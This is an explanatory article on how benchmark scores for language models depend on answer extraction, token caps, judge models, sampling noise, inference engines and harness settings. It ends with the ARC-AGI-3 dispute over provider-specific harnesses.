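When a scoring program can't extract an answer from a response, sometimes the response doesn't contain one. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) examined 160 responses to Korean questions from which its extractor could get no answer, and only two contained a valid one. The rest rambled, repeated the options or never answered, so it was fair to count them as wrong.

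Testers can tell the two cases apart by reading a sample of the failures, and they can correct the marks if they have saved the responses. *SEPAL* reports that, during development, its rule for yes-or-no questions missed answers such as "A: Yes". The researchers fixed the extractor that all their methods shared and marked every affected response again, without generating new ones.

### Why step-by-step reasoning seemed to hurt

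In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) found a much larger error in their own harness. They audited small open-weight models on five benchmarks with five prompts each, using 500 questions per combination. On ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option school science questions, four of the prompts asked for a direct answer. The fifth told the model to think step by step and give the letter on the last line.

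Five models averaged 79.6% with the direct prompts and 14.2% with the step-by-step prompt. All five fell below the 25% expected from guessing. The cause was a mismatch between the prompt and the scoring rule:

1. The scorer gave a mark only if the response, or its last line, began with the right letter.
2. With a direct prompt, the model could reply with just the letter, so the rule worked.
3. With the step-by-step prompt, the response usually opened with a word such as "Looking" or "First", so its first character was no longer the answer.
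4. The last line was usually a sentence with the letter somewhere inside it, such as "The correct answer is B", so it began with the wrong character too.
5. The scorer marked the response wrong, whatever the model had concluded.

Karmakar and Chatterjee corrected the scores in two ways, using the same saved responses. The first method used a program to search each response for phrases such as "the correct answer is" or, if it found none, for a lone letter near the end. The second added "Final answer:" to each response and made the model choose one letter from A to D.

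| Model | Direct prompts | Step by step, original scorer | Phrase search | Forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1% | 9.8% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2% | 18.0% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.5% | 19.8% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.3% | 12.8% | 74.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.7% | 10.4% | 71.0% | 89.6% |
| Average | 79.6% | 14.2% | 75.5% | 80.8% |

The phrase search recovers nearly the whole loss. With it, the step-by-step prompt still averages four points below the direct prompts, but that gap comes from Qwen, which sometimes kept repeating a letter or ran into the 256-token cap. In those cases, the search picked up a letter that wasn't Qwen's answer. Without Qwen, the averages are 77.0% for the direct prompts and 76.7% for the step-by-step prompt.

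The forced letter is a less strict test of the scorer, because it gives the model another chance to answer even when its reasoning was unfinished. Still, both repairs suggest that the scorer caused the collapse. A poor repair can leave much of the error in place. When Karmakar and Chatterjee used a simpler rule that mostly searched backwards for a lone letter, the five models scored between 47% and 71%. A tester comparing a direct prompt with a reasoning prompt therefore needs an extractor that works equally well on both.

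### Prompt sensitivity or a token cap?

Karmakar and Chatterjee also measured each model's spread, the gap between its best and worst scores across the four direct prompts. R1 Distill 7B, one of the small DeepSeek models that Ku also tested, had the largest spread on all five benchmarks. On SST-2, where models label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, its spread was 91.6 points. Mistral-7B had the next largest, at 50.0.

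The harness allowed only 32 tokens for the answer with these prompts, and a reasoning model may use all of them on the start of its reasoning. What looks like extreme sensitivity to wording may therefore be an effect of the token limit.

The size of the spread supports this explanation. No score can exceed 100%, so a spread of 91.6 points means the model scored at most 8.4% with its worst prompt. Guessing between two labels would score about 50%, and a model that misunderstood the prompt but still named a label should have scored much closer to that, unless it consistently swapped the two. Most responses to that prompt probably contained no label.

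A low token limit can make two wordings of a prompt score very differently even when the model's answers to both are equally accurate. Suppose one wording gets an immediate answer, the other gets 300 tokens of reasoning before the answer, and both answers are right 90% of the time. With a limit of 32 tokens, the first scores 90% and the second scores 0%, because its output is cut off before the answer. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, both score 90%.

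This explanation is an inference that Karmakar and Chatterjee don't propose and their supplement doesn't test. The supplement correlates spread with model size but doesn't rerun the DeepSeek model with a higher cap, which would be the obvious check. Their conclusion that larger models aren't reliably more stable doesn't depend on whether the explanation is right. Leaving out the DeepSeek model lowers the rank correlation between size and spread on SST-2 from 0.26 to about 0.12, and both are weak.

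Another result in the audit could be real sensitivity to the prompt. When the instruction came before a single-sentence input and the request for an answer came after the input, all five main models scored 6 to 47 points lower on both SST-2 and AG News, a news-sorting task. The same change moved scores on the two reasoning benchmarks by at most about six points in either direction.

Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that a model may continue a short sentence instead of classifying it, which would be a real failure to follow the prompt. But Mistral-7B fell from 88.4% to 43.4% on SST-2, which is worse than guessing, so some of its responses probably had no label that the scorer recognised. The repairs covered only ARC-Challenge, so it isn't clear how much of these losses better scoring would recover.

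### How much sensitivity disappears with better marking?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from the scoring. They tested seven models without a thinking phase on six benchmarks, with 12 prompts for each. They scored the responses with a conventional method where there was one, and also used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, giving it the question, the right answer and the model's response.

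On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's score ranged from 25% to 90% with the conventional method, with a standard deviation of 28 points across the prompts. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over 12 prompts. A range of 1.7 would fit.)

Hua and colleagues also checked whether the prompts ranked the models in the same order. In this table, a correlation of 1 means that they always did, and 0 means that the rankings were unrelated:

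| Benchmark | Conventional method | Rank correlation, conventional | Rank correlation, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Option probabilities | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | Option probabilities | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Option probabilities | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Words shared with the stored answer | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | Extraction, then an algebra check | 0.96 | 0.96 |

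On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional method compared option probabilities, while the judge marked written answers. Both the way the model answered and the way it was marked changed, so the improvement doesn't come from marking the same responses better. The results show that option probabilities change a lot with the prompt, but not that a program reading the written answers would have done badly.

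NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, is a better test of marking because both methods score written answers. Word overlap with the stored answer is a poor measure there, since "Fifty years" earns only half marks if the stored answer is "50 years". On MATH, the conventional extractor simplifies expressions before it compares them, and it was as stable as the judge. A carefully built extractor can therefore mark answers without a second model, at least for maths. The MATH prompts contained worked examples, so that part of the study wasn't zero-shot.

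Older models show the same pattern. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the judge cut the standard deviation across prompts from 14.1 points to 1.8. Many of Sclar and colleagues' early experiments also relied on the probabilities of the allowed answers, so part of the sensitivity they found may come from that method.

Better marking doesn't remove all of the sensitivity to prompt wording. Human markers checked 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. Gemma-2 was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 68% of the MATH questions. Gemma-2 therefore got nearly half of the GPQA-Diamond questions right under some prompts and wrong under others, although Hua and colleagues conclude that the prompts had minimal impact on correctness. The average can stay stable because these changes cancel out, as Sadrieh also found.

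The rank correlation of 0.50 on GPQA-Diamond is harder to interpret because it covers only four models. If their scores are nearly tied, scoring a few questions differently is enough to reorder them.

### Errors that judge models add

A judge has to be good enough for the job. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured how often different markers agreed with their reference verdicts:

| Marker | ARC-Challenge | GPQA | MATH |
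|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-based extractor | 89.0% | 68.0% | 73.3% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B as judge | 50.2% | 65.9% | 58.7% |
| JudgeLM 33B, trained for judging | 65.4% | 73.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen-3 14B as judge | 99.1% | 95.3% | 93.6% |
| Small classifier trained on marked answers | 99.4% | 93.5% | 93.7% |

The small judge did worse than simple pattern matching on all three benchmarks, and a model built for judging did worse on two. The classifier has only 210 million parameters, but the researchers trained it on about a million marked answers. The reference verdicts come from another language model, so these figures could miss errors that the models share.

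Even a fairly accurate judge can be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. They agreed on 88.3% of the answers, and in nearly all the other cases the judge rejected an answer that the humans accepted. Overall, the humans accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge 62.1%. In the formula above, h was 85% and f about 3%. The judge tended to reject answers that were right but short on detail. If it did so equally often under every prompt, all the scores would be too low by a similar amount, but it could lower the score of a prompt that asks for brief answers more than the others.

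According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges tend to accept wrong answers when they have no stored answer to compare with, and to reject right answers that are missing from the stored answer.

Such errors are less likely when the second model only copies out the final answer and a program marks it. *LogicSkills* (2026) checked 100 extractions of this kind and found one clear mistake and one doubtful case.

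The judge needs its own prompt, which may bring back the sensitivity to wording that the judge was supposed to remove. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested this on 25 judges in response to Hua and colleagues. It reworded the judges' prompts, for example from "Is this statement factually correct?" to "Is the following statement accurate?" It also repeated identical prompts to measure how often judges disagreed with themselves anyway, and subtracted that disagreement. Rewording lowered a judge's agreement with itself by an average of 5.7 points on facts and 18.1 points when it rated summaries for coherence from 1 to 5.

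These figures probably overstate the problem for benchmarks with short answers. The judges in *JudgeSense* had to assess whether each statement was true, while a benchmark judge usually only has to compare a response with the stored answer. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the stored answers for ARC-Challenge. When they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, no model's average score changed by more than 0.8 points.

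## How far does a score move when nothing is changed?

On a test with 30 questions, a reasoning model's score can easily change by ten points between two runs with the same prompt, token cap and settings. On MATH-500, which has 500 questions, it usually changes by about a point. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reliably prevent these changes, because the computers may round their sums differently each time.

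### Which questions, and which answers

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the uncertainty in a score into data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since the model would do somewhat better or worse on another test of the same kind with different problems. Prediction noise comes from the answers, which can differ each time the model gets the same question, mainly because the software draws each token at random.

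Suppose the model has a chance pᵢ of getting question i right, and the average of these chances over N questions is p. The variance of the score from one run is then

variance = [variance of the pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / N = p(1 − p) / N

The variance of the pᵢ reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model, and the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) reflects how much its answers change between runs. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is the square root of the total. At a score of 50%, it is 9.1 points on AIME's 30 questions, 3.6 on GPQA-Diamond's 198, 2.2 on MATH-500 and 1.4 on GSM8K.

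Averaging several runs reduces only the part that comes from changing answers. Suppose a model takes a 30-question test on which it always solves ten problems, never solves another ten, and solves the remaining ten half the time. These are the standard errors of its average score, in points:

| Runs averaged | From changing answers | From the choice of questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 9.1 |
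| 4 | 2.6 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 16 | 1.3 | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

(The columns don't add up because variances add but standard errors don't.) After 64 runs, the tester knows almost exactly how the model does on these 30 problems, but not much more about how it would do on another 30.

Lowering the temperature doesn't solve this either. Wang compared temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, and found about the same total error at both. Most of the error came from the model's answers changing between runs at 0.8, and from the choice of questions at 0.2. A model that always gives the same answers gets the same score every time, but that score is no better a guide to how it would do on other questions.

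### Why it helps to use the same questions

Testing two prompts on the same questions removes much of the error that comes from the choice of questions, because a hard question lowers both scores. Suppose the model in the example behaves the same way under both prompts, so the true difference is zero. If each prompt gets its own 30 questions and one run, the standard error of the difference is 12.9 points. If they share the same 30 questions, it is 7.5 points, because the only remaining error comes from answers that change between runs. With 16 runs of each prompt, the standard error falls to 1.9 points on shared questions but only to 10.7 on separate ones.

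Different questions are hard for different prompts and models, so some error from the choice of questions remains. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, changes in the models' answers between runs contributed more to the error of a paired comparison than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% have to differ by 11 points for the difference to be clear if the analysis ignores that they answered the same questions. Either pairing the questions or averaging many runs reduces the required difference to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

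Wang also gives a rule of thumb for one run each on shared questions: the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of a single score. For scores near 50%, this gives the following minimum differences at the usual 5% significance level:

| Benchmark | Questions | Separate questions | Shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 30 | 25 points | 18 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 9.8 points | 7.0 points |
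| MATH-500 | 500 | 6.2 points | 4.4 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 3.8 points | 2.7 points |

The rule is only approximate. Two prompts for the same model may agree on more questions than two different models do, which would make smaller differences detectable. Groups of related questions make small differences harder to detect, and Wang's figures don't correct for them.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same text

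Even at temperature zero, the same prompt can produce different text, because computers round after each addition and the result can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A model computes the probability of each token from a very large number of such sums, and the rounding can change which token it picks when two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in which a model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one computer setup, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another. The two responses differ from that token on, and a reasoning model may still have thousands of tokens to write.

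The order of the sums can change even on the same machine. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the main reason is that servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the software divides up the sums. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, so the same request can get a different response at a busy time than at a quiet one.

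The lab sent the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The improved version of that software took 42 seconds on a speed test that normally took 26.

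Yuan and colleagues measured what this does to scores. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 computer setups, combining two types of graphics processor (GPU), two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. These are the standard deviations of the 12 scores, in points, with a common 16-bit number format (BF16) and a more precise 32-bit one:

| Model | AIME 2024, 16-bit | AIME 2024, 32-bit | MATH-500, 16-bit | MATH-500, 32-bit |
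|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill Qwen 7B (reasoning) | 9.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| R1 Distill Llama 8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The abstract describes the largest standard deviation, 9.2 points, as "up to 9% variation", which makes the spread sound smaller than it is. With that standard deviation, the best and worst of the 12 scores must be at least six problems, or 20 points, apart. But 12 scores give only a rough estimate, and 9.2 is probably somewhat too high, because the true standard deviation can't be above 9.1 if the answers to the 30 problems vary independently.

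On MATH-500, the same model's score hardly changed, even though more than 90% of its responses in the 16-bit format differed between setups. Some answers changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, and these changes mostly cancelled out over 500 questions.

The 32-bit format almost removes the variation but doubles memory use and running time. The lab's software avoids the doubling but gives identical results only on one type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a system that gives identical results across GPU types. Averaging many runs also works for a tester who only needs a reliable score. When Yuan and colleagues sampled tokens at random and averaged 64 runs, the two reasoning models' average AIME scores had a standard deviation of less than one point across six setups.

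### Five engines, one model

An inference engine is the program that runs a model. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five engines with a reference program, Hugging Face's transformers. They kept the model, prompts, number format and GPU the same, set the temperature to zero and sent one request at a time. This is how R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored:

| Program | GSM8K | GPQA-Diamond |
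|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.5% | 33.3% |
| vLLM | 78.3% | 33.8% |
| SGLang | 78.2% | 31.3% |
| llama.cpp | 78.2% | 31.8% |
| LMDeploy | 73.5% | 35.9% |
| Ollama | 61.9% | 27.3% |

The GSM8K scores span 16.6 points, but four of the six lie within 0.3 points of each other. Pape and colleagues traced most of the remaining difference to default settings. Ollama penalises tokens that have already appeared, which suits maths poorly because solutions have to repeat numbers. Switching the penalty off raised Ollama's score by 11.7 points. Ollama and LMDeploy also added an extra marker at the start of the prompt. Removing it raised LMDeploy's score by 4.7 points, level with the others.

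The 16.6-point spread comes mostly from differences in settings rather than chance, and rerunning the test on one engine would not have revealed it. Pape and colleagues ran every configuration 12 times, and Ollama's GSM8K score was identical each time.

The smaller differences on GPQA-Diamond look more like chance. Ollama normally saves and reuses its computations for the start of a prompt, which changes the order in which numbers are added. Turning this off changed Ollama's score by 3.5 points, or seven questions. None of the numerical shortcuts that Pape and colleagues tested consistently raised or lowered scores. Verma found that within one engine, changing only the routine that computes attention (how strongly each token draws on earlier ones) changed the generated text for 39% to 55% of prompts.

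Pape and colleagues found one case in which switching the engine reversed the order of two models. Qwen3 4B led R1 Distill Qwen 7B on GPQA-Diamond by five questions with transformers and trailed it by one with LMDeploy. A lead of five questions out of 198 is too small to rank two models on any engine.

### Claimed gains, tested again

Small reasoning models made rapid progress on AIME in early 2025, according to the papers that introduced them. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested how much of that progress survives repeated runs. They first measured how far each setting moves a score, using nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters:

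| What changed | Largest effect reported |
|---|---|
| Random seed (which tokens the software happens to draw) | 15 points on AIME 2024 |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens, from 0 to 1 | 8 points |
| Computer cluster | 8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Harness | 4.5 points on AIME 2024 |

The paper reports a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across seeds, but the standard deviation of a score based on 30 independent answers can't exceed 9.1 points. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst of 20 runs.

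Chance probably accounts for part of the other effects too. If single runs have a standard deviation of six points, and five identical computers each average ten runs, the highest and lowest averages will typically differ by four or five points. The 4.5-point difference between harnesses comes from one model with three runs in each, and the other model tested scored 26.6% in both. Higher temperatures did generally give better peak scores but less stable ones. A tester who chooses temperature zero to make a score repeatable may therefore also lower it.

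The models did best with a maths-specific prompt inside their own chat template. Leaving out the template lowered scores, especially for models trained to follow instructions. Low output limits also reduced scores by cutting off responses, as in the tests of token caps.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under one standard setup, with ten runs on each year's AIME. Several were versions of R1 Distill 1.5B trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The table gives their gains over that base model, which scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and 22.3% on AIME 2025. The 95% margins are calculated from the published standard deviations and cover only the variation between reruns on the same problems.

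| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 ± 4.8 | −1.0 ± 4.1 |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 ± 5.6 | +0.4 ± 4.7 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 ± 4.5 | +1.7 ± 5.1 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 ± 4.0 | +4.7 ± 4.0 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 ± 5.1 | +8.0 ± 4.2 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, but the retest found no clear gain. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. They add that the gains all fall within the range of scores the base model gets in single runs.

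That comparison shows why one run per model isn't enough, but it is too strict for averages of ten runs, whose standard error is about a third as large. By the margins above, STILL-3 and FastCuRL also improved on the 2024 problems. It is less clear whether they improved at maths in general. The researchers see the smaller gains on the 2025 problems as a sign that the training had overfitted to older ones, but with only 30 problems a year, the choice of problems could also be the reason.

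Other gains held up. Oat-Zero started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model without this kind of reasoning training, and raised its MATH-500 score from 64.3% to 79.4%, a gain far larger than the variation between reruns.

R1 Distill 7B averaged 52.3% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs. The total standard error of one run at that score is 9.1 points, so the choice of problems accounts for roughly 6.6 points. The paper recommends at least ten runs on small benchmarks. Averaging ten runs would reduce the error from variation between runs to 2.0 points but leave the error from the choice of problems unchanged.

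### Thirty runs of twelve models

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) repeated each test 30 times. The revised version covers 12 models and six benchmarks, which range from number puzzles to writing sonnets and have 50 to 109 questions each. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average score, 76%, compared with 65% for DeepSeek V3.2.

Other leads were less consistent. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, o4-mini beat its nearest rival, Claude Haiku 4.5, in 88% of head-to-head runs. If a tester had run each model once, o4-mini would not have come out ahead about one time in eight. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, o4-mini would lead 98% of the time with three runs of each model averaged, and more than 99% of the time with five.

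The 88% applies only to the 100 HotpotQA questions in the test and isn't the probability that o4-mini is better at such questions in general. The study's confidence intervals have the same limit, because they come from resampling runs, not questions. Their median width for the models fell from about five points with three runs to 1.9 with 30. But the standard error of a 50% score on 100 questions is five points, and much of that can come from the choice of questions.

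Potatmitis and colleagues also report that scores varied as much at temperature zero as at 0.7. They tested this on GPT-4.1 Nano with methods that make many calls per question, such as searching through possible solutions. Small differences have more chances to matter over many calls than in one, so the result may not apply to single-call tests of reasoning models.

Clearer prompts and better answer extraction raised the average score of all ten methods tested on GPT-4.1 Nano but left the spread between runs about the same. When the model answered directly, its score rose from 10.6% to 31.3%. Thirty runs with the original prompt and extractor would have given a precise estimate, but one that was about 20 points too low.

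### A rule for two prompts or two caps

To find out how much a score varies by chance, a tester can run one condition twice with nothing changed and count the questions whose mark changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Call this number F. If each prompt or cap then gets K runs on the same questions, the difference in the average number of right answers exceeds run-to-run variation when it is larger than

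2 × √(F / K)

This works because a question that the model gets right with probability p is marked differently in two runs with probability 2p(1 − p). The question also adds 2p(1 − p) to the variance of the difference between the two totals. F therefore estimates the variance of that difference, and averaging K runs divides that variance by K.

Suppose two identical runs get different marks on 30 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. With one run of each prompt, the scores must differ by more than 2 × √30, or about 11 questions (5.5 points), to stand out from run-to-run variation. With four runs of each, an average difference of 5.5 questions (2.8 points) is enough. R1 Distill 7B has a standard deviation of 6.3 points on AIME 2024, so two single runs must differ by about 18 points, and two averages of ten runs by about 6.

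The tester should count changed marks instead of comparing the two totals, since two runs can both get 120 questions right even though 30 questions are marked differently. Wang makes the same point about estimating variation from several runs. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions. If F is below about ten, the rule is too rough, and the tester needs more repeats. If one condition varies more than the other, the tester should repeat both and use the average F.

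If the test has been run at temperature zero under two token caps, part of this check needs no extra runs. When a response finished under both caps but its mark changed, the change reflects run-to-run variation, as it probably did in the study by Guedes de Souza and Panisson. Counting these changes probably underestimates the variation across the whole test, because the responses that finish under both caps are mostly to easier questions.

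The engine, its version and the hardware should stay the same throughout. Alternating between the two conditions also helps, because a provider can change a model's service during the test, as Fan suspected with Claude Sonnet. If the tester has tried many prompts, the best score is partly due to luck, so the prompt that achieved it needs new runs before the rule applies.

A difference that passes this test is real for these questions, but it may not hold for others of the same kind. To check whether it does, the tester can find the difference between each question's average marks under the two conditions, then divide the standard deviation of these differences by √N. This gives a standard error that accounts for variation in both the model's answers and the choice of questions. The gap between the two scores should be at least twice this standard error.

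## How should two models be compared?

A tester can run two models under identical settings to see which does better under those conditions, or give each model the settings that suit it best to get closer to what each can do. The two approaches can put different models first, as they did in November 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from small computer games, so the tester has to decide what the comparison is for before choosing the settings.

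### Identical settings or the best for each?

Identical settings stop a tester from working harder on one model than on the other. If a tester tries 20 prompts on one model and only one on the other, the first model gets 20 chances to do well, and its best score will be partly luck. Testing with fixed settings also costs less, and another tester can add a third model later under the same conditions.

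But using the same setting for two models can still favour one of them. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, Manik and Wang (2026) gave seven open models the same questions from four benchmarks, using three kinds of prompt: a plain question, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and that request with worked examples. The models' ranking changed with the prompt. On one benchmark they also capped every response at 256 tokens. Such a cap favours models that answer at once, since Qwen3-8B used 256 tokens on thinking alone in Verma's test.

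Phi-4-Reasoning failed some maths problems because the harness could not extract a final answer from its responses. Manik and Wang reasonably treat this as a real weakness for anyone who would run the model in similar software, but these failures are weak evidence of how well the model does maths.

Giving each model its best settings avoids these problems but creates others. The tester can always try one more prompt or a better set of tools, and a developer knows its own model better than its rivals'. To keep the comparison fair, the tester can try the same number of prompts on each model, with the same practice questions and spending limit, and then run the real test on new questions.

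| What the reader wants to know | Settings that suit the comparison |
|---|---|
| What each model can do | The best for each, after an equal search on practice questions |
| What each does at a given cost | Several effort settings for each, compared where the costs match |
| What a user gets by default | Each provider's own defaults |
| What each does inside one particular program | That program's settings for both |

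### ARC-AGI-3: one test, two leaders

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize foundation, tests reasoning with games that have no written rules or stated goal. The model picks an action, sees what changes and picks again, so each game takes many calls, unlike the single-call tests in earlier sections. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with first-time human players. A score of 100% means the model finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

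The dispute about settings began in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the games ARC Prize uses for official scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor result to the harness, which discarded the model's hidden thinking after every action, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

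OpenAI kept the model's thinking between actions and turned on compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it. On a separate set of public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI recommends that testers use these settings because ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, use them too. That is a good argument for readers who want to know how those products perform, but a weaker one for readers who plan to use the model in software that handles its history differently.

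ARC Prize replied that its official scores use no provider-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder. The Decoder also reported a disagreement over whether the interface ARC Prize used for OpenAI's models lacked features that Claude's interface already had. If it did, the test conditions were less equal than they looked.

OpenAI's score for Sol isn't comparable with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, although The Decoder presented OpenAI's result as a claim that Sol beats Opus 5. Opus 5's score came from the official games, which seem to be harder than the public ones, since Sol did worse on them with the same harness. Only Sol had the new settings. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the foundation was short of time and tested Opus 5 only at high effort, so a higher setting might have raised its score.

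In September, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. The standard harness lets any model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls and compacts long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the total cost at each effort setting, including these:

| Effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
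|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The adapter raised the score and lowered the cost at every setting, so the higher scores didn't come from spending more. It also made Astra's scores less sensitive to the effort setting. They varied by about three points across effort settings with the adapter, compared with 45 with the standard harness.

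The models that followed in the autumn show how the choice of harness affects a ranking. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports most of these figures from the results the foundation released on 4 December. Fable's adapter score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

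Fable's 97.7% on the *Results* page is almost certainly an adapter score. The page doesn't label the harness, but its figures for the other two models match their adapter scores. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave Fable a slightly lower score of 79% on the standard harness in November. Fable leads by about nine to eleven points on the standard harness, whichever of its scores there is used, and Astra leads by 2.3 points with the adapter.

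Astra's lead is the less certain of the two. With the adapter, the earlier Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% depending on the effort setting, and high effort beat maximum effort by 1.3 points. A 2.3-point gap between two models could easily come from the same kind of variation. The models also score so close to the maximum with the adapter that the test can hardly separate them. The evidence supports the conclusion that Fable does better when a model has to rely on its own notes, and that this advantage disappears when the software preserves each model's reasoning.

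ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models through one minimal interface. It uses the adapter to measure how well a model works with the features its provider designed for it, and it has said it will publish both scores with labels. Labels matter because the unlabelled *Results* page lists GPT-5.6's standard score of 7.78% in the same column as GPT-6's adapter score of 99.95%. GPT-6 scores 37 points higher with the adapter than with the standard harness, so the change of harness accounts for 37 points of the apparent 92-point rise. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* made a similar complaint after OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare the era of artificial general intelligence.

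### What independent evaluators do now

Artificial Analysis gives every model the same prompts but varies the token cap and temperature. Reasoning models get their own token caps and a temperature of 0.6, unless the developer recommends a different temperature. Models without a thinking phase get a temperature of 0 and a cap of 16,384 tokens, or fewer if the model can't handle that many.

The firm repeats small tests more often than large ones. It runs 40 hard science problems from the CritPt test five times, and 3,000 factual questions once. Five runs of 40 problems still give less information than one run of 200 different problems.

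Some questions fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Artificial Analysis retries a failed call to a provider up to 30 times, and it doesn't publish results that persistent failures have distorted. If all of a model's available providers block a question, its score may fall slightly.

Evaluators increasingly publish costs beside scores. Since June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) has listed the average cost, time and output tokens per task for every model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* joins a model's scores at different effort settings with a line to show how much each increase in effort adds. In June, ARC Prize still showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. That old limit would have hidden every GPT-6 Astra run in the table above.

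The UK AI Security Institute publishes its harness, Inspect, as free software. Testers can set the token cap, the reasoning effort and the number of repeats, and Inspect saves the stop reason with each response. They can therefore calculate the truncation rate afterwards, but they still have to choose a suitable cap.

Repeating a test with one prompt shows how much the score varies by chance. The tester has to use several prompts to find out how much the score depends on the wording.

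### Sampling prompts instead of choosing one

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes running a model on a random sample of all the wordings that keep a task's meaning. The tester uses the results to estimate the model's average score across those wordings and how much the score varies. The method also estimates how many wordings the sample needs. The paper tested five leading models of the time and found that their scores varied substantially with the prompt, even for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

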